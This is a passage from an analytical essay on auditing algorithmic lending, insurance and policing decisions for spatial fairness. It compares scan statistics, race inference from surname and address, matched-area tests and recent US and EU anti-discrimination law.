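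Small places are harder to audit. An average US ZIP code holds about 1/30,000 of the population. If a lender approved 60% of applicants nationally and nobody in one such ZIP code, the left-hand side of Kearns and colleagues' formula would be about 0.00002, far below any tolerance an auditor is likely to set. Multicalibration error is usually weighted by group size in the same way. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore also reports a version that divides by group size, so that a large error in a small group stays visible. But Guy and colleagues found that a measure that ignores the greater randomness of small groups is mostly noise, so auditors of small zones have to choose between missing real errors and reporting random ones.

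An auditor needs many applicants in each zone to tell a real shortfall from chance. Suppose the overall approval rate is 60% and group B's rate in some zone is 50%. With 500 group B applicants in the zone, chance typically moves the rate by about 2 points, so a 10-point shortfall is clear evidence of a real difference. With 20 applicants, chance typically moves it by about 11 points, so the same shortfall could easily be chance. The shortfall becomes significant at the conventional 5% level with about 92 applicants. But an auditor who runs that test on 30,000 ZIP codes with no real differences will still flag about 1,500 of them. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm to 5% requires about 550 group B applicants per ZIP code, or more than 16 million nationwide, and dependence between neighbours' outcomes raises the requirement further.

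*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that adding groups takes little extra data, because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of their number. Halving the tolerated error, however, takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary calibration, and a meaningful guarantee for a small zone needs a very small tolerance. In practice, software stops dividing the data at some minimum size. Tax and colleagues' default settings do not let a tree split off a set of fewer than 160 training records.

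### Compressing data for thousands of groups

Fair-PCA can also need more dimensions when there are more groups. Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018) proved in *The Price of Fair PCA* that, for k groups, d + k − 1 dimensions are enough to match the best fair result in d dimensions. Two sexes therefore need at most one extra dimension, and 1,000 ZIP codes at most 999. Saxena and colleagues misstate the result as k + 1 dimensions for k groups.

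*Multi-Criteria Dimensionality Reduction with Applications to Fairness* (Tantipongpipat, Samadi and colleagues, 2019) has since sharply reduced the number of extra dimensions, to √(2k + 1/4) − 3/2, rounded down, for k groups. That is 43 for 1,000 ZIP codes and 243 for 30,000, which is still too many for a typical lending table. The credit-default data in Samadi and colleagues' experiments have only 21 dimensions, and keeping all of them loses nothing, so a guarantee that allows 43 extra dimensions is useless there.

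Fair-PCA only makes the compressed data equally accurate for each group, so the data can still reveal where people live. To hide location, *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (2023) instead makes the compressed columns uncorrelated with group membership. With m groups, this can rule out up to m − 1 directions in the data, so with 1,000 ZIP codes and a table of 21 columns, it may rule out every direction.

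Defenders of existing methods respond that the protected groups are racial groups. There are only a handful of these, so the compression removes a few dimensions at most. They see the limit as a problem for people who want location itself to be a protected attribute.

### When the auditor has to infer race from the address

The argument so far depends on the lender knowing each applicant's race. US mortgage lenders do, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires them to collect it. Most other consumer lenders do not, so auditors fall back on the estimate from surname and address. The method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses this formula:

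Pr(race | surname, place) ∝ Pr(surname | race) × Pr(place | race) × Pr(race).

The formula assumes that among people of one race, surname and place are unrelated. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) lists reasons to doubt this. Relatives often live near each other, and ethnic groups that share a census category, such as Indian and Chinese Americans, have different surnames and cluster in different places.

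The auditor then has to turn probabilities into a gap, and one way is to assign each person to the more likely group. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows how large the error can be when address is the only clue. In its example, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood that is 70% one race and nobody in a poor neighbourhood that is 70% the other. The true gap in approval rates is 40 points, but the auditor counts everyone as the local majority race and measures 100. In the city of West and East, the same method gives 30 points instead of 24.

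The alternative is to count each person partly in each group, weighted by the probability that they belong to it. For West and East this gives the true gap of exactly 24 points, because approval there depends only on district. If the lender also discriminates between neighbours, so that group A's approval rate is 20 points higher than group B's within each district, the true gap rises to 31 points, even with the districts' overall rates unchanged at 70% and 40%. The weighted estimate from addresses alone stays at 24, because it depends only on those overall rates.

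The result is worse for North and South. Race can't be inferred from address there, so the weighted estimate shows no gap in either district, although the true gap in each is 20 points. If surnames can be used to identify the right group 80% of the time, adding them lets the auditor recover about 7 of the 20 points.

Errors in real data are also large. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) checked the weighted method against North Carolina's voter file, which records race. The true gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 points, but the weighted method gave 24.1. The paper's own method gave 48.5. This second method assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, place and other known characteristics, which would be false for a lender that discriminates by name. In small-business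 lending, *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that BISG's errors shrank the measured gap in loan approvals by 43%.

These errors are not random. *STRATA* (2025) cites research in which BISG often classified members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as white. An auditor needs data on these people to separate the effect of race from the effect of place, because they live where their own group is rare.

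Mistakes of this kind can send money to the wrong people. *Awareness in Practice* (Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed, 2020) describes the case of Ally Financial, a car lender that regulators accused in 2013 of overcharging more than 230,000 minority borrowers. The CFPB used BISG to decide who should receive money from the $80 million settlement, and some white borrowers got cheques. Insurance regulators are now considering similar estimates, according to Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), who cite draft testing rules in Colorado and a circular letter in New York.

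### Where the argument holds

Saxena and colleagues go too far when they call standard fairness constraints "mathematically insufficient" for spatial uses. They argue that nearby outcomes are not independent and that results depend on boundaries. But a citywide racial gap does not depend on how the city is divided, and dependence between neighbours affects how certain an auditor can be of the gap, not its size. A lender that closes the gap has removed a real disparity, even if no one worked out which feature was responsible.

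Their objection is much stronger below the level of the city, and the example of North and South is a good reason to look there. Kearns and colleagues' guarantees assume independent records, and an auditor who checks groups by place has to start with places that somebody has chosen. The case for existing methods then depends on much of the spatial theory it was meant to avoid.

The view that existing fairness methods are enough is most convincing for a large mortgage lender, which records race and may have thousands of applicants in a single city. A car lender with a few dozen customers per ZIP code has to estimate race partly from the address, and its audit can find no bias even when the lender treats neighbours of different races very differently.

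## The case that outcomes should not depend on place

An auditor who treats location as the protected attribute needs only people's addresses and the decisions made about them, not their race. A car lender that would otherwise have to guess its customers' race can instead check whether the chance of getting a loan varies by location.

In *Auditing for Spatial Fairness* (2023), Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues built an audit on the view that outcomes should not depend on place. They want mortgage decisions not to depend on the applicant's home address, partly to prevent redlining and partly to prevent a kind of forced gentrification, in which a lender systematically rejects applicants from a poor urban area to attract wealthier people. A comparison by race would not detect this second practice if the area had the same racial mix as the rest of the city. They also mention crime forecasts,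 which can lead to over-policing in some areas and under-policing in others if their accuracy varies across a city.

Another argument draws on the purpose of anti-discrimination law. US law has typically protected characteristics that people cannot change, and courts have extended the idea to those that are too difficult or too important to ask someone to change. Saxena and colleagues argue that a home address meets this standard for low-income families, who often cannot move even with a housing voucher. But they would protect location together with attributes such as race, since decisions based on location alone are not unlawful.

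### Searching the map for unusual regions

Spatial fairness, as Sacharidis and colleagues define it, applies demographic parity to regions instead of groups of people. Write R for a region and L for an applicant's location. Ideally,

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | L ∈ R) = Pr(Ŷ = 1) for every region R,

so the approval rate inside any region equals the rate outside it. No useful model can meet this requirement, because a region can be as small as one house, where the approval rate for a single applicant is either 0% or 100%. The audit therefore asks whether regions differ by more than chance would produce. It uses the spatial scan statistic, a method that Martin Kulldorff published in 1997 and that researchers have used to find clusters of disease.

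The auditor first chooses candidate regions, such as grid cells or squares of several sizes, and then compares two hypotheses. Under the null hypothesis, every applicant on the map has the same chance of approval, so the number of approvals in a region behaves like the number of heads in repeated tosses of one biased coin. Under the alternative, the chance inside some region differs from the chance outside it. Separate rates inside and outside a region always fit the data at least as well as a single rate, so the auditor measures how much better they fit.

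For a group of m applicants with k approvals, the logarithm of the likelihood at the best-fitting rate is

ℓ(k, m) = k ln(k/m) + (m − k) ln(1 − k/m).

If a region has n applicants and p approvals, and the whole map has N applicants and P approvals, the log-likelihood ratio for the region is

LLR = ℓ(p, n) + ℓ(P − p, N − n) − ℓ(P, N).

Suppose a lender approves 620 of 1,000 applicants overall, including 45 of the 100 in one region. Outside the region it approves 575 of 900, or 64%. The three terms are ℓ(45, 100) = −68.81, ℓ(575, 900) = −588.65 and ℓ(620, 1000) = −664.06, so the LLR is 664.06 − 68.81 − 588.65 = 6.60. The observed decisions are over 700 times as likely under separate approval rates inside and outside the region as under a single rate.

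An LLR this high would be decisive for a region chosen in advance, because chance alone produces one only about once in 3,600 tries. But an auditor who searches 1,000 unrelated regions of a perfectly fair map will find at least one LLR this high about a quarter of the time. The test must therefore take the search into account.

It does so by simulation. The auditor leaves every applicant in place, gives each one a random decision with a 62% chance of approval, searches all the candidate regions and records the highest LLR. After, say, 999 simulations, the auditor ranks the real map's highest LLR among the simulated ones. If it comes third out of 1,000, the p-value is 0.003.

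A small p-value is evidence against fairness because a fair lender would rarely produce such a stark region. The auditor should therefore declare the model unfair when the p-value is at or below a chosen level, such as 0.005. Sacharidis and colleagues reverse this rule in their paper, calling an algorithm spatially fair if the p-value is below the level, and repeat the slip in their slides. Their experiments apply the rule correctly, treating a region with a p-value below 0.005 as evidence of unfairness. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns*, which builds on their method, also gives the correct rule.

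A large p-value does not prove that a lender is fair, since the map may contain too few applicants to detect unfairness. The scan can also miss racial discrimination entirely. In the invented city of North and South, if the two groups live evenly mixed within each district, no region stands out even though the groups' approval rates are 20 points apart.

### Mortgages across the United States

Sacharidis and colleagues tried their audit on Bank of America's public mortgage records for 2021. They kept the 206,418 applications that the bank had approved (62%) or denied, and placed each at the centre of its census tract. They laid a grid of 100 by 50 cells over the country and ran the scan at a significance level of 0.005, which in this audit required an LLR above 9.6. The region with 45 approvals out of 100 would not have met this threshold.

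The scan found 59 significant cells. The cell with the highest LLR, about 1,000, is in northern California, where the bank approved 84% of almost 8,000 applications. So the audit's strongest evidence of unfairness comes from a place where applicants did unusually well. The test is designed to detect differences between the inside and outside of a cell in either direction.

A second search replaced the grid with 2,000 squares around 100 centres, with sides from about 10 to 200 kilometres. Of these, 700 were significant. Many overlapped, so Sacharidis and colleagues picked out 28 that did not. These included a small area near Tampa with 473 applications and a much larger one around Orlando with 4,783.

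Approval rates clearly differed across the country by more than chance would explain. The audit cannot show why, because it controlled for neither income nor race, although the public mortgage register records both. Applicants in northern California may simply have had higher incomes. The grid is also too coarse to detect redlining, since each cell is tens of kilometres across and can contain hundreds of neighbourhoods.

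A finer grid would run into the same shortage of data that hampers audits by race. The bank had about four applications per census tract, and a cell where it rejected everyone would have needed about ten to reach this audit's cut-off. The bank could therefore have rejected every applicant in a typical tract without the scan flagging it. Sacharidis and colleagues regard it as a strength that the scan does not flag such small samples, because an earlier score from Xie and colleagues, which averages the variation between areas over many grids, gives them the most weight.

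### Recognising serious crimes in Los Angeles

The same scan can compare error rates between places. Sacharidis and colleagues trained a classifier on Los Angeles crime reports from 2010 to 2019 to predict whether an incident was serious. The classifier used the time, the police precinct, the type of place, the weapon, and the victim's age, sex and descent. It was right 78% of the time but recognised only 58% of the 61,266 serious crimes in the test data.

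The scan covered only those serious crimes, which makes it a spatial version of equal opportunity. On a 20 by 20 grid, it found five significant cells. In one of them, in Hollywood, the classifier recognised 51% of almost 3,000 serious crimes, seven percentage points below the city's rate.

This result is harder to explain away than the mortgage map. The comparison includes only serious crimes, so differences in how much serious crime each area has cannot produce the gap. Hollywood may still have more of the kinds that the classifier misclassifies most often, but even then the classifier would be understating crime there.

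### Similar treatment for people who live close together

Another way to protect location is to require that people who live near each other receive similar decisions. Shaham and colleagues apply the individual fairness of Dwork and colleagues to maps, using physical distance as the measure of how unlike two people are. If M(l) is the chance that a person at location l gets a favourable decision, the requirement for any two people u and v is

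|M(l_u) − M(l_v)| ≤ d(l_u, l_v).

The distance d between two people is measured differently depending on the kind of rule. Under a distance-based rule, a decision depends on how far someone is from a reference point. For example, a health-food shop that sends offers to its 100 nearest customers may reach only a rich neighbourhood and miss a poorer one that begins just beyond the hundredth customer. Here d is the difference between two people's distances from the shop, scaled so that the farthest customer is at 1. Under a zone-based rule, a decision depends on which side of a line someone lives on, such as the border between a "high-risk" and a "low-risk" insurance district. In that case d is the distance between the two people's homes on the map.

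Suppose the shop gives customers closer than 0.5 a 90% chance of an offer and everyone else a 10% chance. The chances for customers at 0.49 and 0.51 then differ by 80 percentage points, although the rule allows only 2.

Checking every pair of people is slow. With 12,000 people there are about 72 million pairs. Shaham and colleagues instead replace the model's scores with a smooth curve, a polynomial P(x) = a₀ + a₁x + … + aₙxⁿ, that cannot change too quickly. They call it c-fair if

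|P(x) − P(y)| ≤ c|x − y|

for any two distances x and y. They proved that a polynomial is c-fair on distances between 0 and 1 if

1·|a₁| + 2·|a₂| + … + n·|aₙ| ≤ c.

This is because the left-hand side is an upper limit on how steep the curve can be anywhere in that range. For the shop, the line P(x) = 0.9 − 0.8x meets the condition with c = 1. The customers at 0.49 and 0.51 now have chances of 50.8% and 49.2%, a difference of 1.6 points, which is within the 2 allowed. If c is larger than 1, the curve can follow the original scores more closely, but neighbours' chances can differ more.

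To make the fitting easier, Shaham and colleagues use a separate limit for each coefficient:

|aᵢ| ≤ 6ic / (n(n + 1)(2n + 1)).

Together, these limits imply that no two people's scores can differ by more than 3c/(2n + 1), however far apart they live. With c = 1, a curve of degree 5 can vary by at most 0.27 across the whole map, and a curve of degree 20 by only 0.07. This explains why a higher degree made the curve fit the original scores worse in the experiments. Very large values of c avoid flattening the curve but protect almost no one. At c = 25, one of the values for which Shaham and colleagues report running times, two customers whose distances differ by 4% of the maximum can have scores of 0 and 1.

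Shaham and colleagues tested the distance-based version on New York taxi fares. A neural network judged whether each fare was reasonable, and trips of similar length were supposed to get similar scores. Without correction, 32% of the pairs of trips broke the rule. For the zone-based version, they supposed that Chicago divided its police budget among the cells of a fine grid in proportion to the predicted chance of crime, and 44% of the pairs of cells broke the rule. Setting c = 1 removes the violations in both cases but moves the scores further from the model's own.

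Chicago was harder because a tilted plane, the simplest fair polynomial on a map, fitted the crime predictions badly. Shaham and colleagues therefore added a curve for the east–west position to a separate curve for the north–south position. This sum cannot raise one neighbourhood's score without also raising scores elsewhere along the same north–south or east–west line. With degree 15 and c above 10, more than 70% of pairs met the rule, up from 56%.

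The rule for neighbours and the scan can give opposite results. Suppose the invented city of West and East is a strip one unit long, with each group spread evenly within each district, and the chance of approval falls steadily from 85% at the western edge to 25% at the eastern edge. Neighbours now get nearly identical treatment, and the rule holds with c = 1. But the average is still 70% in West and 40% in East, so the 24-point gap between the racial groups remains, and the scan would flag West and East with an LLR of about 92. Conversely, a lender that alternated between approving and rejecting every second house would fail the rule for neighbours but could pass a scan of large regions.

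### Families who plan around a boundary

Saxena and colleagues object that blurring boundaries takes choices away from people. If a school district has a clear border, a low-income family can make sacrifices to rent a home just inside it and know that its children will get a place. If the chance of a place declines gradually with distance, the family can't tell how much a particular address would help. Wealthy families avoid the problem by living in the middle of the district or paying for private school. Saxena and colleagues cite research in which poorer families missed out on public benefits because they did not know the eligibility rules or found applying too complicated, and they expect fuzzy boundaries to have the same effect.

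The computer scientist Cyrus Shahabi is an author of both this critique and the fair-polynomials paper. The objection is strongest when the border is public and gives a definite entitlement, as a school district's does. Insurers and lenders may never tell customers where their internal risk zones begin, and a family cannot plan around a line it does not know about. A city could also publish the chance of a school place at each address, but families would still not know whether they would get one.

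The objection is also hard to reconcile with Saxena and colleagues' argument that low-income families cannot realistically change where they live. Both can be true of different families, but then a hard school boundary helps those who can afford to move at some sacrifice and does nothing for those who cannot. A blurred boundary would spread some of the benefit to families just outside the line who could never have moved across it.

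### From a home address to a daily routine

*Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) extends the scan beyond a person's home to their activity space, the set of places where they regularly spend time. Its example is a loan model that uses data on people's movements. Some applicants worship at the same place, shop at the same cheap supermarket in a poor area and spend time on the same residential block. The model approves 40% of them and 60% of everyone else. It has no information on religion or income, but the combination of places can stand in for both. A scan of home addresses might miss this gap, because people with this routine need not live in the same area.

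The method first finds the stops in each person's movements, which in the tests meant staying within about 50 metres for at least ten minutes. It lays a grid over the map and keeps the eight cells that the person visits on the most days. It then finds every combination of cells that appears among at least one person's eight, using a technique that retailers use to find products often bought together. Each combination defines a group, made up of the people who share it. Eight cells can form 255 combinations, so there are far more groups to check than in the original scan. The method compares the approval rate in each group with the rate for everyone else, just as Sacharidis and colleagues compare the inside of a region with the outside. If each person has only one location, the method reduces to theirs.

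No suitable real dataset exists, so the researchers simulated ten days of movement for 100,000 people in a part of Atlanta less than five kilometres across. They lowered or raised the approval rates of people who shared a chosen set of places, creating thousands of datasets in which they knew whom the model had treated differently. They searched each dataset with 40 grids, whose cells ranged from 50 to 1,000 metres. The results below are for about 400 affected people, whose routines all included the same two areas.

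| Gap in approval rates | Datasets in which the method detected the gap | Affected people it identified | Identified people who were really affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 45.1% | 67.1% | 59.5% |
| 30 points | 94.2% | 81.6% | 35.2% |
| 40 points | 99.8% | 92.6% | 19.3% |
| 60 points | 100% | 99.3% | 6.5% |

The last two columns are averages over the datasets in which the method detected a gap. At 20 points, the size of the gap in the loan example, the method missed the gap more than half the time. At 40 points it almost always detected the gap, but about four in five of the people it flagged had been treated normally. Larger gaps show up more easily in combinations of places that only partly match the affected routine. Finer grids flagged fewer people wrongly but often had lower detection rates. All the datasets contained unfair treatment, so these results do not measure how often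 the method would flag a fair model.

Sacharidis and colleagues did not run tests of this kind, so there is no comparable estimate of how many unfair regions their original scan would miss. The new method also needs much more data. A lender has its customers' addresses, but an auditor of activity spaces needs a record of where each person goes, possibly including where they pray.

### Regional gaps with ordinary explanations

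The main objection to all of these methods is that raw differences between places may reflect income or risk. In the earlier example, the lender approved 45 of 100 applicants in a region. Suppose it approves 80% of higher-income applicants and 40% of lower-income applicants, wherever they live. If 12.5% of applicants in the region have higher incomes, compared with about 60% elsewhere, the expected approval rates are 45% in the region and 64% elsewhere. The LLR is still 6.6, even though the lender has not used location.

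*A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* makes the objection in statistical terms. If the null hypothesis allows no regional variation, legitimate clustering counts as evidence against the lender, and the rate of rejections measures "the strength of benign clustering rather than unfairness". In simulated cities, a different audit that did not allow for such clustering flagged 15.9% of fair systems, about three times the intended 5%. Taken literally, independence from location would also prevent an insurer from charging more for flood cover in a rainy area than in a desert.

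Sacharidis and colleagues reply that a flagged region is a starting point for investigating whether the difference is justified. This is a reasonable use of the scan, which narrows a map of 50,647 locations to a few dozen areas and accounts for how many places the auditor has searched. But it weakens the original claim, because their test declares a region unfair when it is only suspicious until someone checks for a justification. Keeping the stronger claim requires arguing that income should not excuse a regional gap, just as it does not excuse a racial gap under demographic parity. For the Bank of America map, an auditor could start with the same public register and compare applicants with similar incomes inside and outside the northern California cell.

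## The case that place matters only through protected groups

Comparing applicants with similar incomes would rule out income as an innocent explanation for a regional gap, but Saxena and colleagues think this comparison alone would still not test for anything unlawful. US law generally lets companies decide by location but not by race or national origin, so a test based only on location cannot separate lawful differences from unlawful ones.

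Such a test can wrongly flag a lender with no racial gap, and it can miss racial gaps that exist. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants in one district and 40% in another, and the districts have the same racial mix and equally creditworthy residents. With enough applicants, Sacharidis and colleagues' scan would flag this lender, although neither racial group does worse than the other. The same scan misses the racial gaps within North and South.

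### Protecting race and location together

Saxena and colleagues propose making location a joint protected attribute with the characteristic it stands in for, such as race, in domains with a history of discrimination by location. Their example extends individual fairness. If applicants i and j are alike in every respect that is not protected, then

D(i) ≈ D(j),

where D is the decision, whatever the race and location of either applicant.

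Including location matters in the city of West and East, where comparing neighbours of different races shows no gap. Under the joint rule, the auditor also compares a group A applicant in West, who has a 70% chance of approval, with a group B applicant in East who has the same finances and a 40% chance. The lender can't use the district to justify the difference. Including race matters in North and South, where the districts look equal until the auditor separates the groups.

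But the joint rule is stricter than the law that inspired it. It covers applicants who differ only in location, so it also prohibits a lender from treating two districts with the same racial mix differently, even though Saxena and colleagues accept that this is lawful. To match the law, an auditor would also have to check that the differences together disadvantage one group.

Where a joint attribute is impractical, Saxena and colleagues would treat location as immutable, meaning something a person can't reasonably change. Researchers have built tools that tell rejected applicants how to improve their chances. Such a tool might suggest earning $2,000 more a year, but it should not tell someone with a PhD to undo the degree or, for the same reason, tell a poor family to move. This version would restrict lenders much less, because they could still price by address as long as they did not advise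 poor applicants to move.

### Comparing areas that differ in race

*Legally-Compliant Spatial Fairness Framework* (Saxena, Mathur and Shahabi, 2025) turns the legal view into an audit that builds on the scan statistic. For each cell of a grid, the auditor records attributes that a lender may consider, such as income, and protected attributes, such as the share of Black applicants. The auditor then looks for pairs of cells that are close on the first set of attributes and far apart on the second, and tests whether their outcomes differ. The test modifies the scan statistic to compare one cell with another instead of comparing a region with the rest of the map.

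If the cells have n₁ and n₂ applicants, of whom the lender approves p₁ and p₂, the natural form of the statistic is

LLR = ℓ(p₁, n₁) + ℓ(p₂, n₂) − ℓ(p₁ + p₂, n₁ + n₂),

with ℓ defined as for the scan. Take two cells with 100 applicants each and similar incomes. Group B makes up 80% of applicants in the first and 20% in the second, and the lender approves 45 in the first and 65 in the second. The LLR is 4.07, and chance alone produces one that high in about one pair in 230. A map of 1,000 cells has 499,500 pairs, however. If 1% of them qualify for comparison, more than 20 will look this unequal by chance, so the auditor has to allow for the search, for example by simulating random decisions as in the original scan.

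Matching deals with the objection that a regional gap may only reflect income. In the earlier example, a lender approved 45 of 100 applicants in a region because few had higher incomes. The audit would match that region with another with equally few high earners but a different racial mix. The lender would approve about 45% there too, so the gap would disappear.

The table below applies four tests to three invented cities, assuming that applicants' finances are the same everywhere.

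| Test | West and East | North and South | Two districts with the same racial mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare places, ignoring race | Gap | No gap | Gap |
| Compare races within each district | No gap | Gap | No gap |
| Joint rule for race and location | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| Compare matched areas that differ in race | Gap | Nothing to compare | Nothing to compare |

The matched comparison is the only one of the four that flags West and East without also flagging the lawful difference in the last column. It misses the discrimination in North and South because both districts have the same racial mix, so an auditor who knows applicants' race still needs to compare applicants of different races directly.

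### Choices that can change the result

*Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* criticises the matched comparison on several grounds, the first being that the auditor needs a measure of similarity for each task, which may take detailed knowledge of the domain. Suppose people in West and East have the same incomes, but credit scores are lower in East. An auditor who matches on income will pair the districts and find a 30-point gap. One who also matches on credit scores may find the districts too different to compare, and the lender passes. Choosing what to match on is hard partly because past exclusion from credit can lower a score.

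Matching areas on average income can also mislead an auditor. Suppose everyone in one area earns $60,000, while in another area half the people earn $20,000 and half earn $100,000. The average incomes are equal, but a lender that requires $50,000 would approve everyone in the first area and half of the second, without considering race or place. The auditor would wrongly flag this lender.

*Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* also warns that someone could hide an unfair area by merging it with a fair one. Suppose a lender approves 40 of 100 applicants in an area where 90% belong to group B, and 350 of 500 in a matched area where 10% do. The LLR is 15.7, which is strong evidence of a difference. If the first area is merged with a neighbouring one that has 400 applicants, 10% of them in group B, and a 70% approval rate, the merged area's approval rate is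 64% and its LLR against the matched area is only 2.0. Its share of group B is 26% rather than 90%, so the auditor might not count the two areas as different in race.

Using several grids makes this harder, but the audit has no principled way to choose their resolution. Its designers also did not measure how often it detects unfair treatment or how accurately it locates the affected areas. A clean result is therefore hard to interpret.

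### Car insurance in Illinois

ProPublica's 2017 investigation of car insurance used a simpler version of the same comparison. According to Jafta and colleagues, ProPublica found that 33 of 34 insurers in Illinois charged average premiums at least 10% higher in majority-minority ZIP codes than in majority-white ZIP codes with similar risk. The insurance industry replied that the results depended on how ProPublica had grouped the data.

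Jafta and colleagues removed the geographic trend from the measure of risk, then reanalysed the Chicago premiums with a smooth surface in place of majority-minority labels. They estimate the gap at about $59 per policy, or 11% to 12% of the median liability premium. But their evidence is weaker than they suggest. A test based on their single best estimate of the surface was inconclusive (p = 0.068). They recalculated the statistic for 500 plausible versions of the surface, found that every result exceeded the threshold, and called this decisive. Because the statistic counts differences in only one direction, random variation in the surface tends to push it up. Unless the threshold allows for the same variation, exceeding it is not additional evidence of unfairness.

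The surface also looks too flat. It gives every ZIP code between a 50% and a 73% chance of being majority-minority, a narrow range for a city whose index of dissimilarity exceeds 70. ProPublica's cruder comparison is still easier to interpret.

The investigation prompted legislators to try a blunter remedy. Jacqueline Collins, then an Illinois state senator, proposed banning ZIP codes from insurance quotes because they can stand in for race, but the bill failed. In February 2023, state representative Will Guzzardi introduced House Bill 2203, which would have banned the use of ZIP codes and other factors unrelated to driving, but it did not become law either. Both bills were motivated by concerns about race but would have protected every driver, including white drivers in expensive white neighbourhoods.

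### What US law covers in late 2026

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, which is a neutral rule that harms a protected group without adequate justification. Either can involve location. A lender that avoids ZIP codes because of the race of the people living there commits disparate treatment, even if it never records anyone's race. The official commentary on Regulation B, the CFPB's rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), also says that a lender may not discriminate because of the race of other people living near the property that secures a loan.

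Evidence of intent is rare when a model makes the decision, so disparate impact has been the more useful claim. The Supreme Court held in 2015, in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims. But even an audit that takes race into account can only begin a case, because the Court also said that a statistical gap is not enough. The plaintiff must identify a policy that causes the gap, and the defendant can argue that the policy serves a valid interest.

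Federal agencies have since turned against the claim. Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025 directed them to eliminate disparate impact from guidance, regulation and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change. A year later, the CFPB published a rule removing the "effects test", Regulation B's name for disparate impact since 1977. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, reports that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

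The CFPB now holds that ECOA does not authorise disparate-impact claims, although KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* notes that the ban on disparate treatment remains. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that before the Regulation B rule took effect, the CFPB had told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing such claims in August.

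The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to delete its disparate-impact regulation and leave the question to the courts. Deleting the regulation would not undo the Supreme Court's 2015 judgment, which only the Court or Congress can change.

The Supreme Court has made no such ruling on credit. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* calls it unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so they could reject the CFPB's. But ECOA protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later overturns it.

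The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations in Massachusetts sued the CFPB over its fair lending rule on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This is the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on 17 September affirming that they will keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including those in housing and lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

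| Decision | Main law | Can a neutral rule about location be unlawful because of its effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | Fair Housing Act and ECOA | Yes under the Fair Housing Act; the CFPB says no under ECOA |
| Car loan or credit card | ECOA | The CFPB says no; courts have yet to settle it |
| Hiring | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Yes; Congress wrote the test into the statute in 1991 |
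| Car insurance | State insurance law | Depends on the state |

These changes weaken the legal argument for bringing race into spatial audits. Saxena and colleagues want fairness definitions to follow anti-discrimination law, and they describe credit as an area where the law covers both kinds of discrimination. On the CFPB's reading, a car lender's 24-point racial gap was no longer unlawful in itself after 21 July, though the same gap at a mortgage lender could still violate the Fair Housing Act. A car lender's critics could still use an audit that includes race, but mainly as evidence of intent or under state law.

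The moral argument doesn't depend on the CFPB. Saxena and colleagues also say that AI researchers have an ethical responsibility to address the effects of location, whatever legal protection it has. Anyone who counts only racial gaps for moral reasons needs to explain why it matters less when a lender avoids a poor white district.

### Residence and ethnicity in Europe

The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed a practice aimed at a whole district in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015). An electricity company had placed the meters in Gizdova mahala, a mainly Roma district of the town of Dupnitsa, on pylons six to seven metres above the ground, compared with about 1.7 metres in other districts. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocery shop in the district and is not Roma, complained that she could not read her meter.

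The Court held that she could rely on the EU's ban on ethnic discrimination because she suffered from the measure alongside her Roma neighbours. If the company had introduced or kept the practice for reasons connected with the ethnic origin of most residents, it was direct discrimination. The Court noted that the company had blamed illegal connections mainly on Roma people and had called the tampering common knowledge without offering evidence. Even without an ethnic motive, the practice could be indirect discrimination, the EU counterpart of disparate impact. It would then be lawful only if necessary and proportionate. The Court doubted that it was, because the practice was stigmatising and stopped everyone in the district from checking their consumption. The Court left the final decision on the facts to a Bulgarian court.

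The judgment supports the view that place matters through protected groups, since the case depended on who lived in Gizdova mahala. But it also protects people outside the group. In the city of West and East, the same reasoning would cover the 100 group A applicants in East, even though a comparison by race counts them as part of the advantaged group.

A French law of 21 February 2014 on urban policy made place of residence a prohibited ground of discrimination in its own right, like origin and sex. Someone who refuses to hire or serve a person because of their address can face criminal penalties, and the victim need not show a link to ethnicity. This suits a country whose census does not ask about race or ethnicity. An auditor there would struggle to find pairs of areas that differ in racial composition, but could still compare decisions by address.

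### Who cannot move, and who gains from location

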